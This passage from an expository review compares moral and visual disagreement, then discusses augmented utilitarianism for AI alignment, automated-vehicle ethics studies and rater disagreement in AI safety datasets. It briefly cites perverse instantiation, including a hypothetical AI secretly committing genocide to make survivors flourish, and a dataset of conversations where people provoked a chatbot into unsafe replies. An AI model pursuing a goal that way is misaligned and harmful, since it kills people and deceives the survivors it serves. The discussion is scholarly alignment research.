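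The two groups did equally well on events that really happened and on harmless invented ones, such as the presence of pets, so Trump supporters did not just have worse memories. Still, most Trump supporters recalled no broken windows, and some of those who did may have been guessing or expressing disapproval. The same doubt applies to the other two studies, since a loyal fan or juror can report something without having seen it that way.

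None of these researchers asked participants whether a reasonable person could have seen something different, so the studies are better evidence that people's impressions differ than that people treat their impressions as fact. Naive realism also can't explain why moral disagreements are more bitter than visual ones, because people were just as sure of the color of the dress. It helps explain why disagreement surprises people, but their anger needs a further explanation.

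### Claims that apply to everyone

Someone who thinks an act is wrong usually thinks that other people should not do it either, even if they see nothing wrong with it. Seeing a dress as white does not make a person think that others have a duty to do anything about it.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, distinguish objectivism from universalism. An objectivist about a moral belief thinks it is correct whatever anyone's perspective, just as it is correct that the Earth has one moon. A universalist thinks it applies to everyone. People can hold either view without the other. Some Jews may think that eating pork is objectively wrong for Jews but not for Christians. Someone else might think that no radio station anywhere should play Britney Spears, but admit that this is only a matter of taste.

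Researchers test whether people are objectivists by describing two characters who disagree about an act and asking whether at least one of them must be mistaken. In earlier studies, most adults said that only one could be right about acts such as cheating and stealing. But both characters usually came from the participants' own society. Sarkissian and colleagues changed this in a story about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passerby. One character, an American, thought the stabbing was wrong, and the other thought it was permissible.

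Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two characters must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when the second character was also American, 4.4 when he came from an isolated culture in the Amazon, and 3.2 when he was an alien with a very different psychology. Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that people are relativists once they consider points of view that are different enough.

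Sousa and colleagues offer another explanation. Participants did not learn whether the victim had consented or had committed a crime, so they may have assumed that the alien took the stabbing for a ritual or a punishment. The two characters would then be judging different acts, and both could be right even if morality is objective. Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 615 Americans, whose answers to follow-up questions supported this explanation. When they changed the design to address these assumptions, most participants gave objectivist answers, even about aliens. In further experiments they varied how unjust the act seemed, and the results supported their view that people are objectivists about harm they consider unjust.

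This reply makes it harder to argue that people are relativists at heart. It also suggests that people judge a moral opponent less severely when they think the opponent has misunderstood the act, much as one viewer of an ambiguous photograph might excuse another. But that allowance is easier to make for an imaginary alien than for a neighbor who votes. The acts in these experiments were also extreme. Hardly anyone defends stabbing strangers, so the answers are weak evidence of how people regard disagreement over abortion or censorship.

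Universalism may lead to conflict more than objectivism does. Moss (2025) points out that plain judgments of right and wrong already help people coordinate and form alliances, and that it is unclear what believing them objectively true adds. A person who wants to stop everyone from eating meat will clash with meat eaters whether or not she believes in moral facts.

### No ruler for wrongness

People can settle an argument about the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler, even though the lines still look unequal, because they already agree on how to measure length.

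Nobody has a similar instrument for measuring wrongness. Courts, elections and referees can decide what happens next, but they don't persuade the losing side that it was wrong. The referees at the Princeton game set the penalties, but the students kept arguing about who had played dirty.

For the experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) needed a set of colored dots and a set of research proposals. They could arrange the dots by the exact amounts of red and blue in each. But ethicality, they write, has at best an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. So they asked 361 people to rate whether researchers should be allowed to carry out the proposals. They called a proposal's average rating its "objective ethicality," while acknowledging that the ratings were subjective.

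The raters agreed closely, so their average ratings were good enough for an experiment. Those averages could not settle a real dispute, because someone who rejects the majority's opinion will also reject a measure based on it.

Moral disputes include questions of fact that researchers can investigate, but the two sides may not trust the same evidence. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group may see a person's mental state as a chemical imbalance, while others see it as normal variation or a spiritual blessing. Each group may then dismiss the others' evidence as unreliable. Researchers also cannot establish some facts, such as what happened in the distant past or how a policy will affect future generations.

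### One law for both sides

People who see different colors can usually leave the difference unresolved. Lyreskog and colleagues argue that the most serious moral disagreements arise where incompatible views collide, typically because people need a common policy and none can satisfy everyone. They imagine a country called Scismoria that is bitterly divided over a traditional practice called Treginda. The government has to either permit the practice or ban it, because doing nothing leaves it legal or illegal by default. A compromise may offend both sides, and a vote may leave the losers feeling excluded.

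By contrast, groups who live apart can disagree for a long time without much trouble. Lyreskog and colleagues support this claim with conceptual analysis and examples rather than data, but it fits the cases where visual disagreements cause trouble. The jurors who watched the protest had to judge the same case, and football fans have to accept the same result. People would probably have argued longer about the dress if a town had to choose one color name for it and fine anyone who used another.

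Lyreskog and colleagues deliberately do not say what Treginda is. They compare it to the war in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to break, and suggest that a trivial issue can divide a society once people connect it with identity, power and risk. If so, the subject of a disagreement matters less than what depends on it. Even a disagreement about color could become a serious conflict if, for example, two political parties adopted the rival colors as badges.

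### Moral conviction

In *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) define a moral conviction as a belief that a person connects with a fundamental sense of right and wrong. They link moral conviction to dogmatism, intolerance and an unwillingness to compromise. They also report that people with strong moral convictions tend not to seek out information that might correct them, and that both liberals and conservatives in the United States are more likely to share articles about highly moralized issues, even when the articles are false.

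Moral disagreements are hard to settle by compromise. A couple who disagree about the color of a wall can choose a third color, but someone who believes that a practice is murder may see a compromise as consenting to some of the murders.

People differ in which issues they treat as moral. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral relevance varies due to Inter‐individual and Intra‐individual differences*, found that people differ in how morally relevant they consider a given use of big data, and that the same person considers some uses more morally relevant than others. An ordinary opinion can also become a moral conviction. In the Netherlands, people long celebrated the feast of Saint Nicholas with his black-faced helper, Zwarte Piet, without much apparent protest. Then growing numbers objected that the figure was racist, and supporters of the tradition organized against them,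 at one point blocking highways to keep protesters away.

D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2021), in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, studied this dispute in three experiments with 823 participants. In the first, 173 Dutch adults who opposed changing Zwarte Piet read one of two versions of an invented news report about activists who wanted to change him. The activists had the same goal and reasons in both versions, but in one they planned to use "understanding, tolerance, and solidarity," and in the other "intimidation, provocation, and, if necessary, violence." Before and after reading it, participants rated how far their position reflected their core moral beliefs.

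Across the experiments, signs that the activists intended to harm people led participants to hold their own position more as a moral conviction. Emotions such as anger, contempt and disgust helped explain the change. The harm in the report came from the activists' methods and had nothing to do with whether Zwarte Piet is racist. Behavior during a conflict can therefore make the original issue seem more like a moral one, which may make the conflict worse. This resembles the loop between perceived harm and wrongness, except that here people see the harm in their opponents' actions.

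The experiments support the claim that perceived harm strengthens conviction, but they do not measure how much this reduces compromise. D'Amore and colleagues describe earlier research as showing an association between moralization and intolerance, so intolerance could also lead people to moralize an issue. All the participants opposed change, so the results may not apply equally to the activists.

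Moral conviction can also do good. Decety and colleagues note that it can give people the courage to oppose injustice even when they suffer for it. Lyreskog and colleagues cite the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement as examples of disagreement that led to moral progress. A society that treated every moral difference like a difference over color would have fewer conflicts, but also fewer such movements.

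### Comparing moral and visual judgments directly

The experiments for which Levari and colleagues made their ethicality scale come closest to directly comparing moral and visual judgments. In one, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each shown for half a second, and said whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6 percent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students kept seeing the same share of blue dots, and their judgments did not change.

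The shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common. It also occurred when they told participants to be consistent, with or without offering $10 to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common instead, the threshold moved the other way.

In the ethical version, 84 students played reviewers on a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share later fell to about 4 percent, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them that it relieves itching.

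This similarity supports the analogy between vision and morality, but it does not show that they share a mechanism. People with two buttons may want to keep using both, which would move their threshold in any task without changing how anything looks to them. The researchers also tested warnings and payments only with the dots, so it is unclear whether people could resist the shift more easily when judging ethics.

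The results suggest that two reviewers could start with the same moral standard and come to disagree because one of them works where unethical proposals are rare. Neither would notice a change in their own standard. The experiments measured changes within people, not disputes between them, so this remains a prediction.

It is also unclear which reviewer would be right. Levari and colleagues say that shoppers should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but that police officers should not start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. They take no position on whether the wider modern meanings of words such as "aggression" and "prejudice" are an improvement. Even with the dots, measuring the light does not determine where blue begins. But people seldom need to agree on where blue begins, whereas an ethics board has to approve or reject a proposal.

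#### How much people differ

Moral disagreements might also cause more conflict simply because people differ more about morality than about what they see. Testing this requires separating the sources of variation in people's ratings. A common way to do so treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + image + rater + (rater × image) + noise

The image term is how much higher or lower people in general rate an image. The rater term is how much higher or lower a particular person rates everything. The combined term covers personal reactions to particular images, such as a usually lenient person rating pictures of hunting severely. Researchers then calculate each term's share of the total variance.

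*The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* provides such figures for moral ratings. Its 2,716 raters, from the United States and Australia, rated batches of images from a set of 2,941 on several scales, including one from immoral to moral. Differences between the images accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in single ratings of morality, and the rest came from the raters and from noise. Raters agreed somewhat more about how pleasant an image was. They agreed less about how strongly it brought to mind each of the five moral foundations, and least of all about fairness.

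People differ even more in their impressions of one another. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* reports that, across ratings of 13 traits, the people being rated accounted for only 10.0 percent of the variance on average. General differences between perceivers accounted for 29.1 percent, personal reactions to particular people for 15.6 percent, and differences between countries for 1.4 percent. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) also describes recent findings that observers can contribute more to the variance in social judgments of faces than the faces do.

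Not all of this variation is disagreement. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* cautions that some raters may score higher or lower overall because of how they use the scale. Someone who never gives a 5 may see the same thing as someone who often does. The study therefore counts only personal reactions to particular voices or faces as real differences in impression. Researchers also need people to rate the same item more than once to separate those reactions from noise.

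None of these studies puts moral ratings and visual judgments, such as color or length, on one scale, and no other study appears to have done so. There is therefore no good measure of whether people differ more about morality than about what they see. The existing figures can't be used for this comparison because they depend heavily on the choice of images. The dress is a single image, so all the variation in what people saw comes from differences between viewers or from noise. In a collection that ranges from cruelty to kindness, the differences between images will look large. In a fair comparison, the same people would answer both kinds of question about the same images, twice each, and the images would be about equally ambiguous for both.

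### Whether one side is mistaken

The real dress was blue and black, and anyone who doubted this could look at it in ordinary light. People who had seen white and gold in the photograph then had to accept that they had been wrong about the cloth, even though nothing was wrong with their eyes. Philosophers dispute whether there is a similar fact behind moral disagreements.

Moral realists believe that moral questions have correct answers, so when two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one is mistaken. The mistake may be as innocent as a viewer's wrong assumption about the light. People disagreed about the dress even though it had a real color, so widespread disagreement does not show that there is no moral fact. The lack of an instrument to measure wrongness does not show this either, because some things were hotter than others before anyone had a thermometer. A majority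 can also be wrong, as most people in Wallisch's surveys were when they recalled seeing white and gold. Realists such as David Brink add that many moral disputes depend on disagreements about nonmoral facts and might end if people settled those. Realism also fits the common belief that people who defended slavery were wrong and not just different. However, realists have difficulty explaining what moral facts are, how people could detect them, and why some disputes seem to continue when everyone agrees on the nonmoral facts.

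Anti-realists believe that people have different moral impressions but no objective fact for them to match, as if there were no dress behind the photograph. J. L. Mackie argued that differences between moral codes are better explained by people's different ways of life than by most people perceiving objective values badly. Some anti-realists are relativists, who think that both sides of a moral disagreement can be right by their own standards. Mackie instead thought that moral claims are meant to describe objective facts and are all false because no such facts exist. Anti-realism explains why nobody has found a way to measure moral truth, and it requires no special faculty for detecting values. Anti-realists can still criticize people for inconsistency or for false beliefs about the world. But they have difficulty explaining why people argue about morality as if someone could be right, and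 in what sense ending slavery was an improvement if no fact made it one.

The studies of folk objectivism show what people assume about moral disagreement. People can be wrong about that too, so the studies don't establish which of these views is correct.

Color is also a less secure standard than it seems. Calling the dress blue means roughly that it looks blue to people with typical vision in ordinary light, which works because nearly everyone accepts those conditions as the test. Some philosophers similarly think an act is wrong if suitable judges would condemn it under suitable conditions. But people who disagree about morality often disagree about who would be a suitable judge.

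Realists and anti-realists can agree that the mother who thought the measles vaccine causes autism was mistaken. They disagree about whether she could also be mistaken in her remaining objection, that the government should not force medical treatment on anyone.

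## A utility function that records who is judging

Developers whose AI system has to act cannot wait for philosophers to settle whether the mother's objection could be mistaken. A system that plans vaccinations for a government will have to rank the options, and the ranking will suit some people better than others. Aliman and Kester proposed in 2019 basing the ranking on a separate utility function for each person who judges. They wanted people to write out these functions, with help from psychology and neuroscience, instead of having a machine learn values from behavior.

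### Two premises from cybernetics

Aliman and Kester begin with two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which holds that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Aliman and Kester conclude that a utility function must be a model of people's moral intuitions to avoid violating them.

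The theorem proves less than the slogan suggests. A regulator responds to changes in a system to keep some result steady, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. Conant and Ashby showed that if a regulator does this as well as possible and is no more complicated than necessary, its response depends only on the state of the system. "Model" here means only this correspondence. A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20 degrees is a model in this sense, although it contains nothing like a picture of the room. The theorem does not show how to discover people's intuitions or that an AI ought to follow them. Aliman and Kester hardly need it, since they also call their conclusion trivially true.

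The argument relies more on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to cope with the different disturbances it meets. If a nurse faces six illnesses that each need a different drug, and the cabinet contains three drugs, at least three illnesses will go uncured. Similarly, a utility function must give the same score to any two cases that differ only in ways it doesn't record. If people judge those cases differently, at least one score will be wrong. A function that records only deaths cannot separate the man who knowingly poisons the water supply from the man who thinks the insecticide is safe. Aliman and Kester treat this as a security problem, because an attacker who knew what the function left out could construct a case that it scores as acceptable but most people find appalling.

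The law requires a minimum amount of variety but doesn't specify how to achieve it. A nurse with more drugs can still choose the wrong one, and recording everyone's shoe size would add variety to a utility function without improving it. Which distinctions matter is a question for psychology, and Aliman and Kester answer it largely with the theory of dyadic morality.

### From outcomes to events

Classical utilitarianism judges an act by its results, so its utility function is U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after the act. Aliman and Kester replace this with U_x(s, a, s′), where x is the perceiver, s is the state of the world before the act, and a is the act.

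If people judge acts by comparing them with a template of an agent harming a patient, the function needs to include who acted, what they did and who suffered. It has no separate variables for the agent and patient, so the descriptions of the two states have to include them. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, point out that the best-known ethical theories each focus on one part of this: virtue ethics on the agent's character, deontology on the act, and consequentialism on the outcome. Their framework, augmented utilitarianism, includes all three and adds the person who judges.

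A utilitarian could reply that U(s′) can account for the agent and the act too, if the description of an outcome includes its history. A death by murder is then a different outcome from a death by accident. This works for the agent and the act but not for the perceiver, because U(s′) still assigns each outcome the same number no matter who is judging.

Aliman and Kester also have a safety reason for including the perceiver. An AI might achieve a goal in a way that nobody intended, which AI researchers call perverse instantiation. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into constant grins. A better goal might not prevent this kind of failure. Aliman and Kester imagine an AI with the goal of making all people flourish, which carries out a secret genocide until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish.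 A function that measures only the well-being of future people would give this outcome a perfect score because it leaves out how horrified people today would be.

A function that scored the whole event as people see it now would count that horror, as long as someone had thought of the plan and asked them about it. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that people cannot rate every possible future, so the danger remains for plans nobody has imagined.

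Their first equation describes where one person's score comes from. Split into two steps, it reads:

state of mind = m_x(event, B_x, E_x, P_x)

U_x(event) = v_x(state of mind)

The event is the whole change from s through a to s′. When person x considers it, the resulting state of mind depends on the event and on x's bodily sensations (B_x), surroundings (E_x) and past experience (P_x). The function v_x then turns that state of mind into a number.

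Suppose two people watch a film of a driverless car swerving onto the sidewalk to avoid a dog. One was once hit by a car, feels her heart race, and is watching beside a busy road. The other grew up with dogs and is watching at home. They see the same event but may give it very different scores. Past experience acts here like the prior in color vision.

The equation lists factors, but no one could calculate it. Aliman and Kester call it naive and simplified, and they say little about v_x except that it should have a scientific basis and that x should choose it. The equation also treats all influences alike. A person's hunger and a lifelong conviction can both change the score, although most people would want an AI to ignore the hunger.

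### Impossibility theorems

Aliman and Kester claim their function has another advantage in decisions that affect how many people will exist and how well they will live. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy all of certain conditions that each seem hard to deny. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that this is a practical problem for AI systems that make important decisions about human lives.

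The simplest of these theorems, by Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions. Suppose everyone in a population has a welfare of 100, and lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raising everyone in this population to 101 and adding many people at 1 does not make things worse, since everyone gains and the new lives are worth living.
2. If the number of added people is large enough, a population of the same total size with everyone at 2 is at least as good, because it is equal.
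3. The same number of people at 3 is better still.
4. Some population at a very high level, which can be the one at 100, is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, including the one at 3.

Together these steps make the original population better than itself, so at least one condition has to go.

Learning values from people does not avoid the problem. Eckersley points out that a learned function that ranks every outcome still has to break one of the conditions, and that the same conflict will appear in the choices of the people who train it. He recommends giving AI systems uncertain objectives. A system could decline to rank some pairs of outcomes, or give only a probability that one is better. He also proved that a certain amount of uncertainty is unavoidable. With a cycle of four conditions like this one, no choice of probabilities can keep the chance of violation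 below one in four for all four conditions.

According to Aliman and Kester, the theorems do not apply to a function that takes the judges' state of mind into account. People in a small and very happy population would find it repugnant to become an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living. But people already in the enormous population might find the opposite change repugnant, since it could require most of them to die out or be killed. A function that scores the change as well as the result can match both groups' judgments.

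This avoids the theorems as philosophers usually state them, because those theorems concern one ranking that holds whoever is judging and however the population came about. But a government could have all four populations among its options from the same starting point. Once the function gives each option a number, it has ranked them all, and that ranking still has to break one of the conditions. Aliman and Kester could answer that the conditions apply only when other things are equal, and that the ways of reaching two populations are never equal. But then they would be rejecting the conditions in practice rather than satisfying them.

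Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, accept Eckersley's uncertain objectives as another solution, as long as the AI asks a person to resolve the uncertainty. Eckersley also considers a rule that would instead have the system choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. Aliman and Kester object that in serious cases this makes it unclear who is accountable, and that if someone has to choose at random, it should be a person.

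### Adding up the judges

Since nobody can rate every event, Aliman and Kester propose an approximation for one area at a time, such as driving. People first agree on a way to test the finished function and on a list of measurable considerations that might matter, from physical injury to legality. Each person then divides a total weight of 1 among the considerations. Each person also chooses how the score should rise with each one, for example in a straight line or leveling off. The final step adds everything up:

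U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ w(n, i) × f(n, i, Cᵢ)

The symbol Σ means "add up," first over the considerations i and then over the people n. Cᵢ is the measurement for a consideration, w(n, i) is the weight that person n gives it, and f is the shape that person chose. Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to voting and allow a panel of experts to stand in for the public.

Suppose a home-care robot finds an elderly man who has fallen and asks it not to call anyone. Act X is to call an ambulance, which scores 1 for protecting his health and 0 for respecting his wishes. Act Y is to do as he asks, which scores 0 for protecting his health and 1 for respecting his wishes. Two people have set the weights, and both chose linear functions.

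| | Weight on health | Weight on wishes | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sum | | | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The robot calls the ambulance, although the second person gets only 0.2 from this and would have gotten 0.8 from the alternative. U_total does not depend on the perceiver, x, so the robot chooses using one number for each act, as it would with an ordinary reward model. The advantage is that the individual weights remain on record, so anyone can check who lost and by how much.

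The sum makes sense only if a point from one person is worth the same as a point from another. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 gives people equal influence, but they may not care equally about the decision. If the second person cared three times as much and the sum reflected this, Y would win by 2.5 to 1.5. The units matter too. If respecting the man's wishes scored 2 instead of 1, Y would win by 1.8 to 1.1. Since people choose their own shapes, someone could also gain influence by choosing a very steep one, unless the designers set limits.

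Comparing people's scores is an old problem in economics. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Eckersley thinks this theorem may not be a problem for AI systems, partly because its restriction on comparing one person's preferences with another's may not apply to them. An AI can add numbers from different people, but somebody has to justify treating those numbers as comparable.

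People could also misreport their weights to get the outcome they want. If the second person claims to care only about the man's wishes, giving them a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0, Y wins by 1.1 to 0.9. If the first person then claims to care only about health, the result is a tie, and the function no longer records either person's true weights. Aliman and Kester do not propose a safeguard against this.

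They answer the worry that agreeing on the list of considerations may be as hard as settling the original dispute. People need to agree only on a list broad enough for everyone, a way to add up the considerations and a test, not on how much each consideration matters. Anyone who thinks a consideration is irrelevant can give it a weight of zero. This makes agreement easier, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a robot should never consider a person's social status, because other people's weights would still count.

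Requiring considerations to be measurable also excludes some of the harms people perceive. Researchers can measure how much a joke about the Bible upsets believers, but not whether the joke mistreats God. A believer who sees God as the victim could therefore record only the harm to believers.

Some of these problems disappear when the AI serves one person. Aliman and Kester suggest letting users of small-scale systems fill in their own moral settings, so nobody has to add up different people's scores. For systems that affect the public, they want the law to limit the allowed settings.

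### Updates and the test of well-being

Moral opinions change, so Aliman and Kester want societies to revise the function at regular intervals, as democracies hold elections. Between revisions, researchers would check whether the function was working, using a test that people had agreed on beforehand. The test could measure satisfaction with the AI system over time, or well-being. One measure of well-being, from the psychologist Martin Seligman, combines positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement.

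This gives the proposal a way to correct itself that a fixed list of rules lacks. But well-being also depends on wages, illness and the weather, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of one AI system. Average well-being could also improve while a minority became worse off. An AI used throughout a society would also affect people's experiences and surroundings, which help shape their judgments. People might then approve of the system at the next revision partly because it had changed them.

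Aliman and Kester also suggest testing a function before anyone uses it. People would experience possible futures through films or virtual reality while researchers measured, from moment to moment, how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. This is meant to correct for people being bad at predicting how they will feel. However, the format can affect their responses. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) reports experiments in which immersive formats led people to focus more on outcomes. People can also feel bad about something without disapproving of it. Someone might be distressed to watch the ambulance take the man away and still think that the robot did the right thing.

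Aliman and Kester hope that moral disagreement will shrink in the longer term. If AI systems made promoting human well-being their main goal, more people would share the experience of living well among others who live well, and their bodies would more often be in a pleasant state. Because moral judgments depend on experience, surroundings and bodily state, they might become more alike. Aliman and Kester imagine this eventually leading to a society in which every person and AI acts according to everyone's moral intuitions.

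They present this as conceivable but offer no data for it. The idea follows from their first equation only if well-being makes people's experiences similar in the ways that matter for morality. A contented monk and a contented banker might still disagree about charity, and people who live equally well can have learned different things about God, animals or the state. More agreement could also mean fewer movements like the suffragettes'.

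### Describing morality and prescribing it

Even a perfect record of what people condemn would not establish what an AI should do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, warn AI designers against deriving an "ought" from an "is." If few people are honest, it does not follow that dishonesty is ethical. They also reject bridging the gap with the assumption that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have, because most people cheat a little and some societies have condoned slavery. A function that accurately summed the moral intuitions of slaveholders would have rated slavery as acceptable.

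One of their examples is the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It collected more than 30 million responses. Kim and colleagues don't object to using these to summarize cultural preferences. But if a culture placed less value on the lives of an ethnic minority, a car that followed its preferences would do the same. The website's scenarios avoided this result by leaving out race, but that is an ethical choice that the responses cannot justify. Whoever draws up Aliman and Kester's list of considerations would have to make the same kind of choice.

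Aliman and Kester reply that augmented utilitarianism identifies what a society should want an AI to do if that society wants to maximize expected utility, as the society itself defines it. They say the framework does not establish what is right. In *Moral programming* they describe it as a scaffold for users or society to fill in. They add that it has to be easy to update because whoever fills it in could always be wrong.

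This answers the objection if taken as a description of a tool. But a government that lets an AI act on U_total needs a reason to think that adding up people's present judgments is a good way to decide. Both that view and the choice of well-being as the test are moral claims.

Kim and colleagues would start with principles that philosophers can justify independently, such as respect for autonomy, and use observation to find out whether an act satisfies them. For example, that principle might forbid overriding the fallen man's wishes, and observation would show what his wishes were. This keeps facts and values separate, but people disagree about such principles too, so developers would still have to decide whose principles to use.

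### Automated vehicles

Aliman and Kester left experiments to future work. Kester has since helped researchers at Utrecht University apply the framework to automated vehicles. Gros (2024) recommended using it to set a vehicle's goals explicitly, arguing that people can inspect and change explicit goals more easily than the workings of a neural network.

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people recruited on campus to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were in traffic scenarios. Physical harm averaged 4.61 in life-or-death situations and 3.91 in ordinary ones. Damage to the car averaged 2.01 in life-or-death situations and 3.80 in ordinary ones, and the legality of the car's action averaged 2.42 and 3.07. The weight a person gives each consideration therefore seems to depend on the situation,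 so one set of weights per person would not be enough. Participants split almost evenly over whether the list of considerations was complete, and the researchers added environmental harm and energy efficiency. They left the final choice to legislators.

A second experiment estimated the weights from the choices of 87 people, mostly students (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*). In each of 24 dilemmas, participants chose one of two actions by the vehicle or no action. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, legality, how responsible the victim was for the danger, and how much of a normal lifespan the victim had lived. The resulting model picks the option with the less serious physical harm, and compares weighted sums only when both options fall in the same broad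 category of harm.

Inferring weights from choices makes exaggeration harder than asking people to state their weights. But it is also a form of value learning, which Aliman and Kester had originally wanted to avoid. On choices the researchers had not used to fit it, the model correctly predicted which of the two actions people chose 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

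The participants disagreed about what a vehicle should consider. Only 19 percent said that the six considerations covered everything, while 48 percent answered "maybe." Some would remove considerations from the list: 23 percent said a vehicle should never take environmental harm into account, and 21 percent said the same of legality. This supports the worry that people would argue about which considerations to include as well as how to weight them.

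The participants also disagreed about the dilemmas. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gros and colleagues think the disagreement mainly reflects real differences in values, since the participants passed attention checks. Some of it may be inconsistency, because some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same dilemma again.

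Despite this disagreement, the researchers fitted one set of weights for life-or-death dilemmas and one for the rest, and applied both to everyone. The version of the utility function estimated from data therefore leaves out the perceiver, whom Aliman and Kester added in 2019. Gros and colleagues explain that models with different weights for different people need larger samples, and recommend them for future research. They also leave open whose preferences should guide a vehicle when people disagree.

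## How much raters disagree about harm, and what models make of it

The people who judged the vehicle dilemmas agreed only weakly, and so do the people whose ratings developers use to train and test AI systems. Many datasets don't show this disagreement, because developers ask only three to five people about each item and then keep a single label. Since 2023, researchers have published several datasets that include every rater's answer, along with the rater's age, gender, and ethnicity or country.

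### Measuring agreement

The share of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha, like the agreement figure for the vehicle dilemmas, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If raters call half of a set of conversations unsafe, two of them would disagree 50 percent of the time by chance, so if they actually disagree 40 percent of the time, alpha is 0.2. If they call only a tenth of the conversations unsafe, chance disagreement falls to 18 percent, and alpha is 0.2 when they disagree about 14 percent of the time. Raters who agree on 60 percent of cases can therefore have the same alpha as raters who agree on 86 percent. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) report that other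 measures gave much higher agreement than alpha on the same data, and suggest that alpha may overcorrect when one answer is more common.

To find out whether people disagree along group lines, researchers calculate alpha among a group's members, and then a matching figure for pairs of one member and one outsider. If the group has a distinct view, its members should agree with each other much more than with outsiders.

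### Conversations, images and comments

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. In the more thoroughly rated part of the dataset, 104 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and safety policy, and one "yes" was enough for a rater's judgment to count as "unsafe." Just over 60 percent of the judgments were "safe," 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure."

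An in-house expert also labeled each conversation, and the majority of raters disagreed with the expert on 34 percent of the conversations. In most of these cases, the expert thought the conversation was unsafe but the majority did not. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, a 2025 reanalysis that included raters Aroyo's team had excluded, gives an alpha of 0.24.

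DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images, allows a closer comparison with vision because its raters judged harm in what they saw. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images. Many of the prompts looked innocent, such as "beautiful secretary," but someone had reported each resulting image as unsafe. Alpha was again 0.24. The researchers deliberately favored images on which earlier raters had split, so this result is compatible with the finding that people can recognize a moral transgression at a glance.

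Participants rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. Women's ratings averaged 1.08 for themselves and 1.33 for others, while men's averaged 0.85 and 1.24. On average, both women and men expected others to find the images more harmful than they did. This counts against a strong form of naive realism, at least when a question prompts people to consider other viewpoints.

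The third dataset, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), compares cultures. The researchers asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the 4,554 comments, all of which were in English. Within regions, alpha ranged from only 0.09 to 0.14. The researchers had again favored disputed comments, so these figures do not show how much people disagree about an average comment.

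Regions differed most over comments that mentioned social groups, such as Christians or transgender people. One comment asked whether growing support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage "change[s] God's law an iota." Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region called it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region did not.

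### How much of the disagreement follows group lines

Groups differ on average, but people in the same group also differ a great deal. In one DICES conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. This large difference has an obvious historical explanation, but race accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance in whether these 48 people called it unsafe, because both groups were divided.

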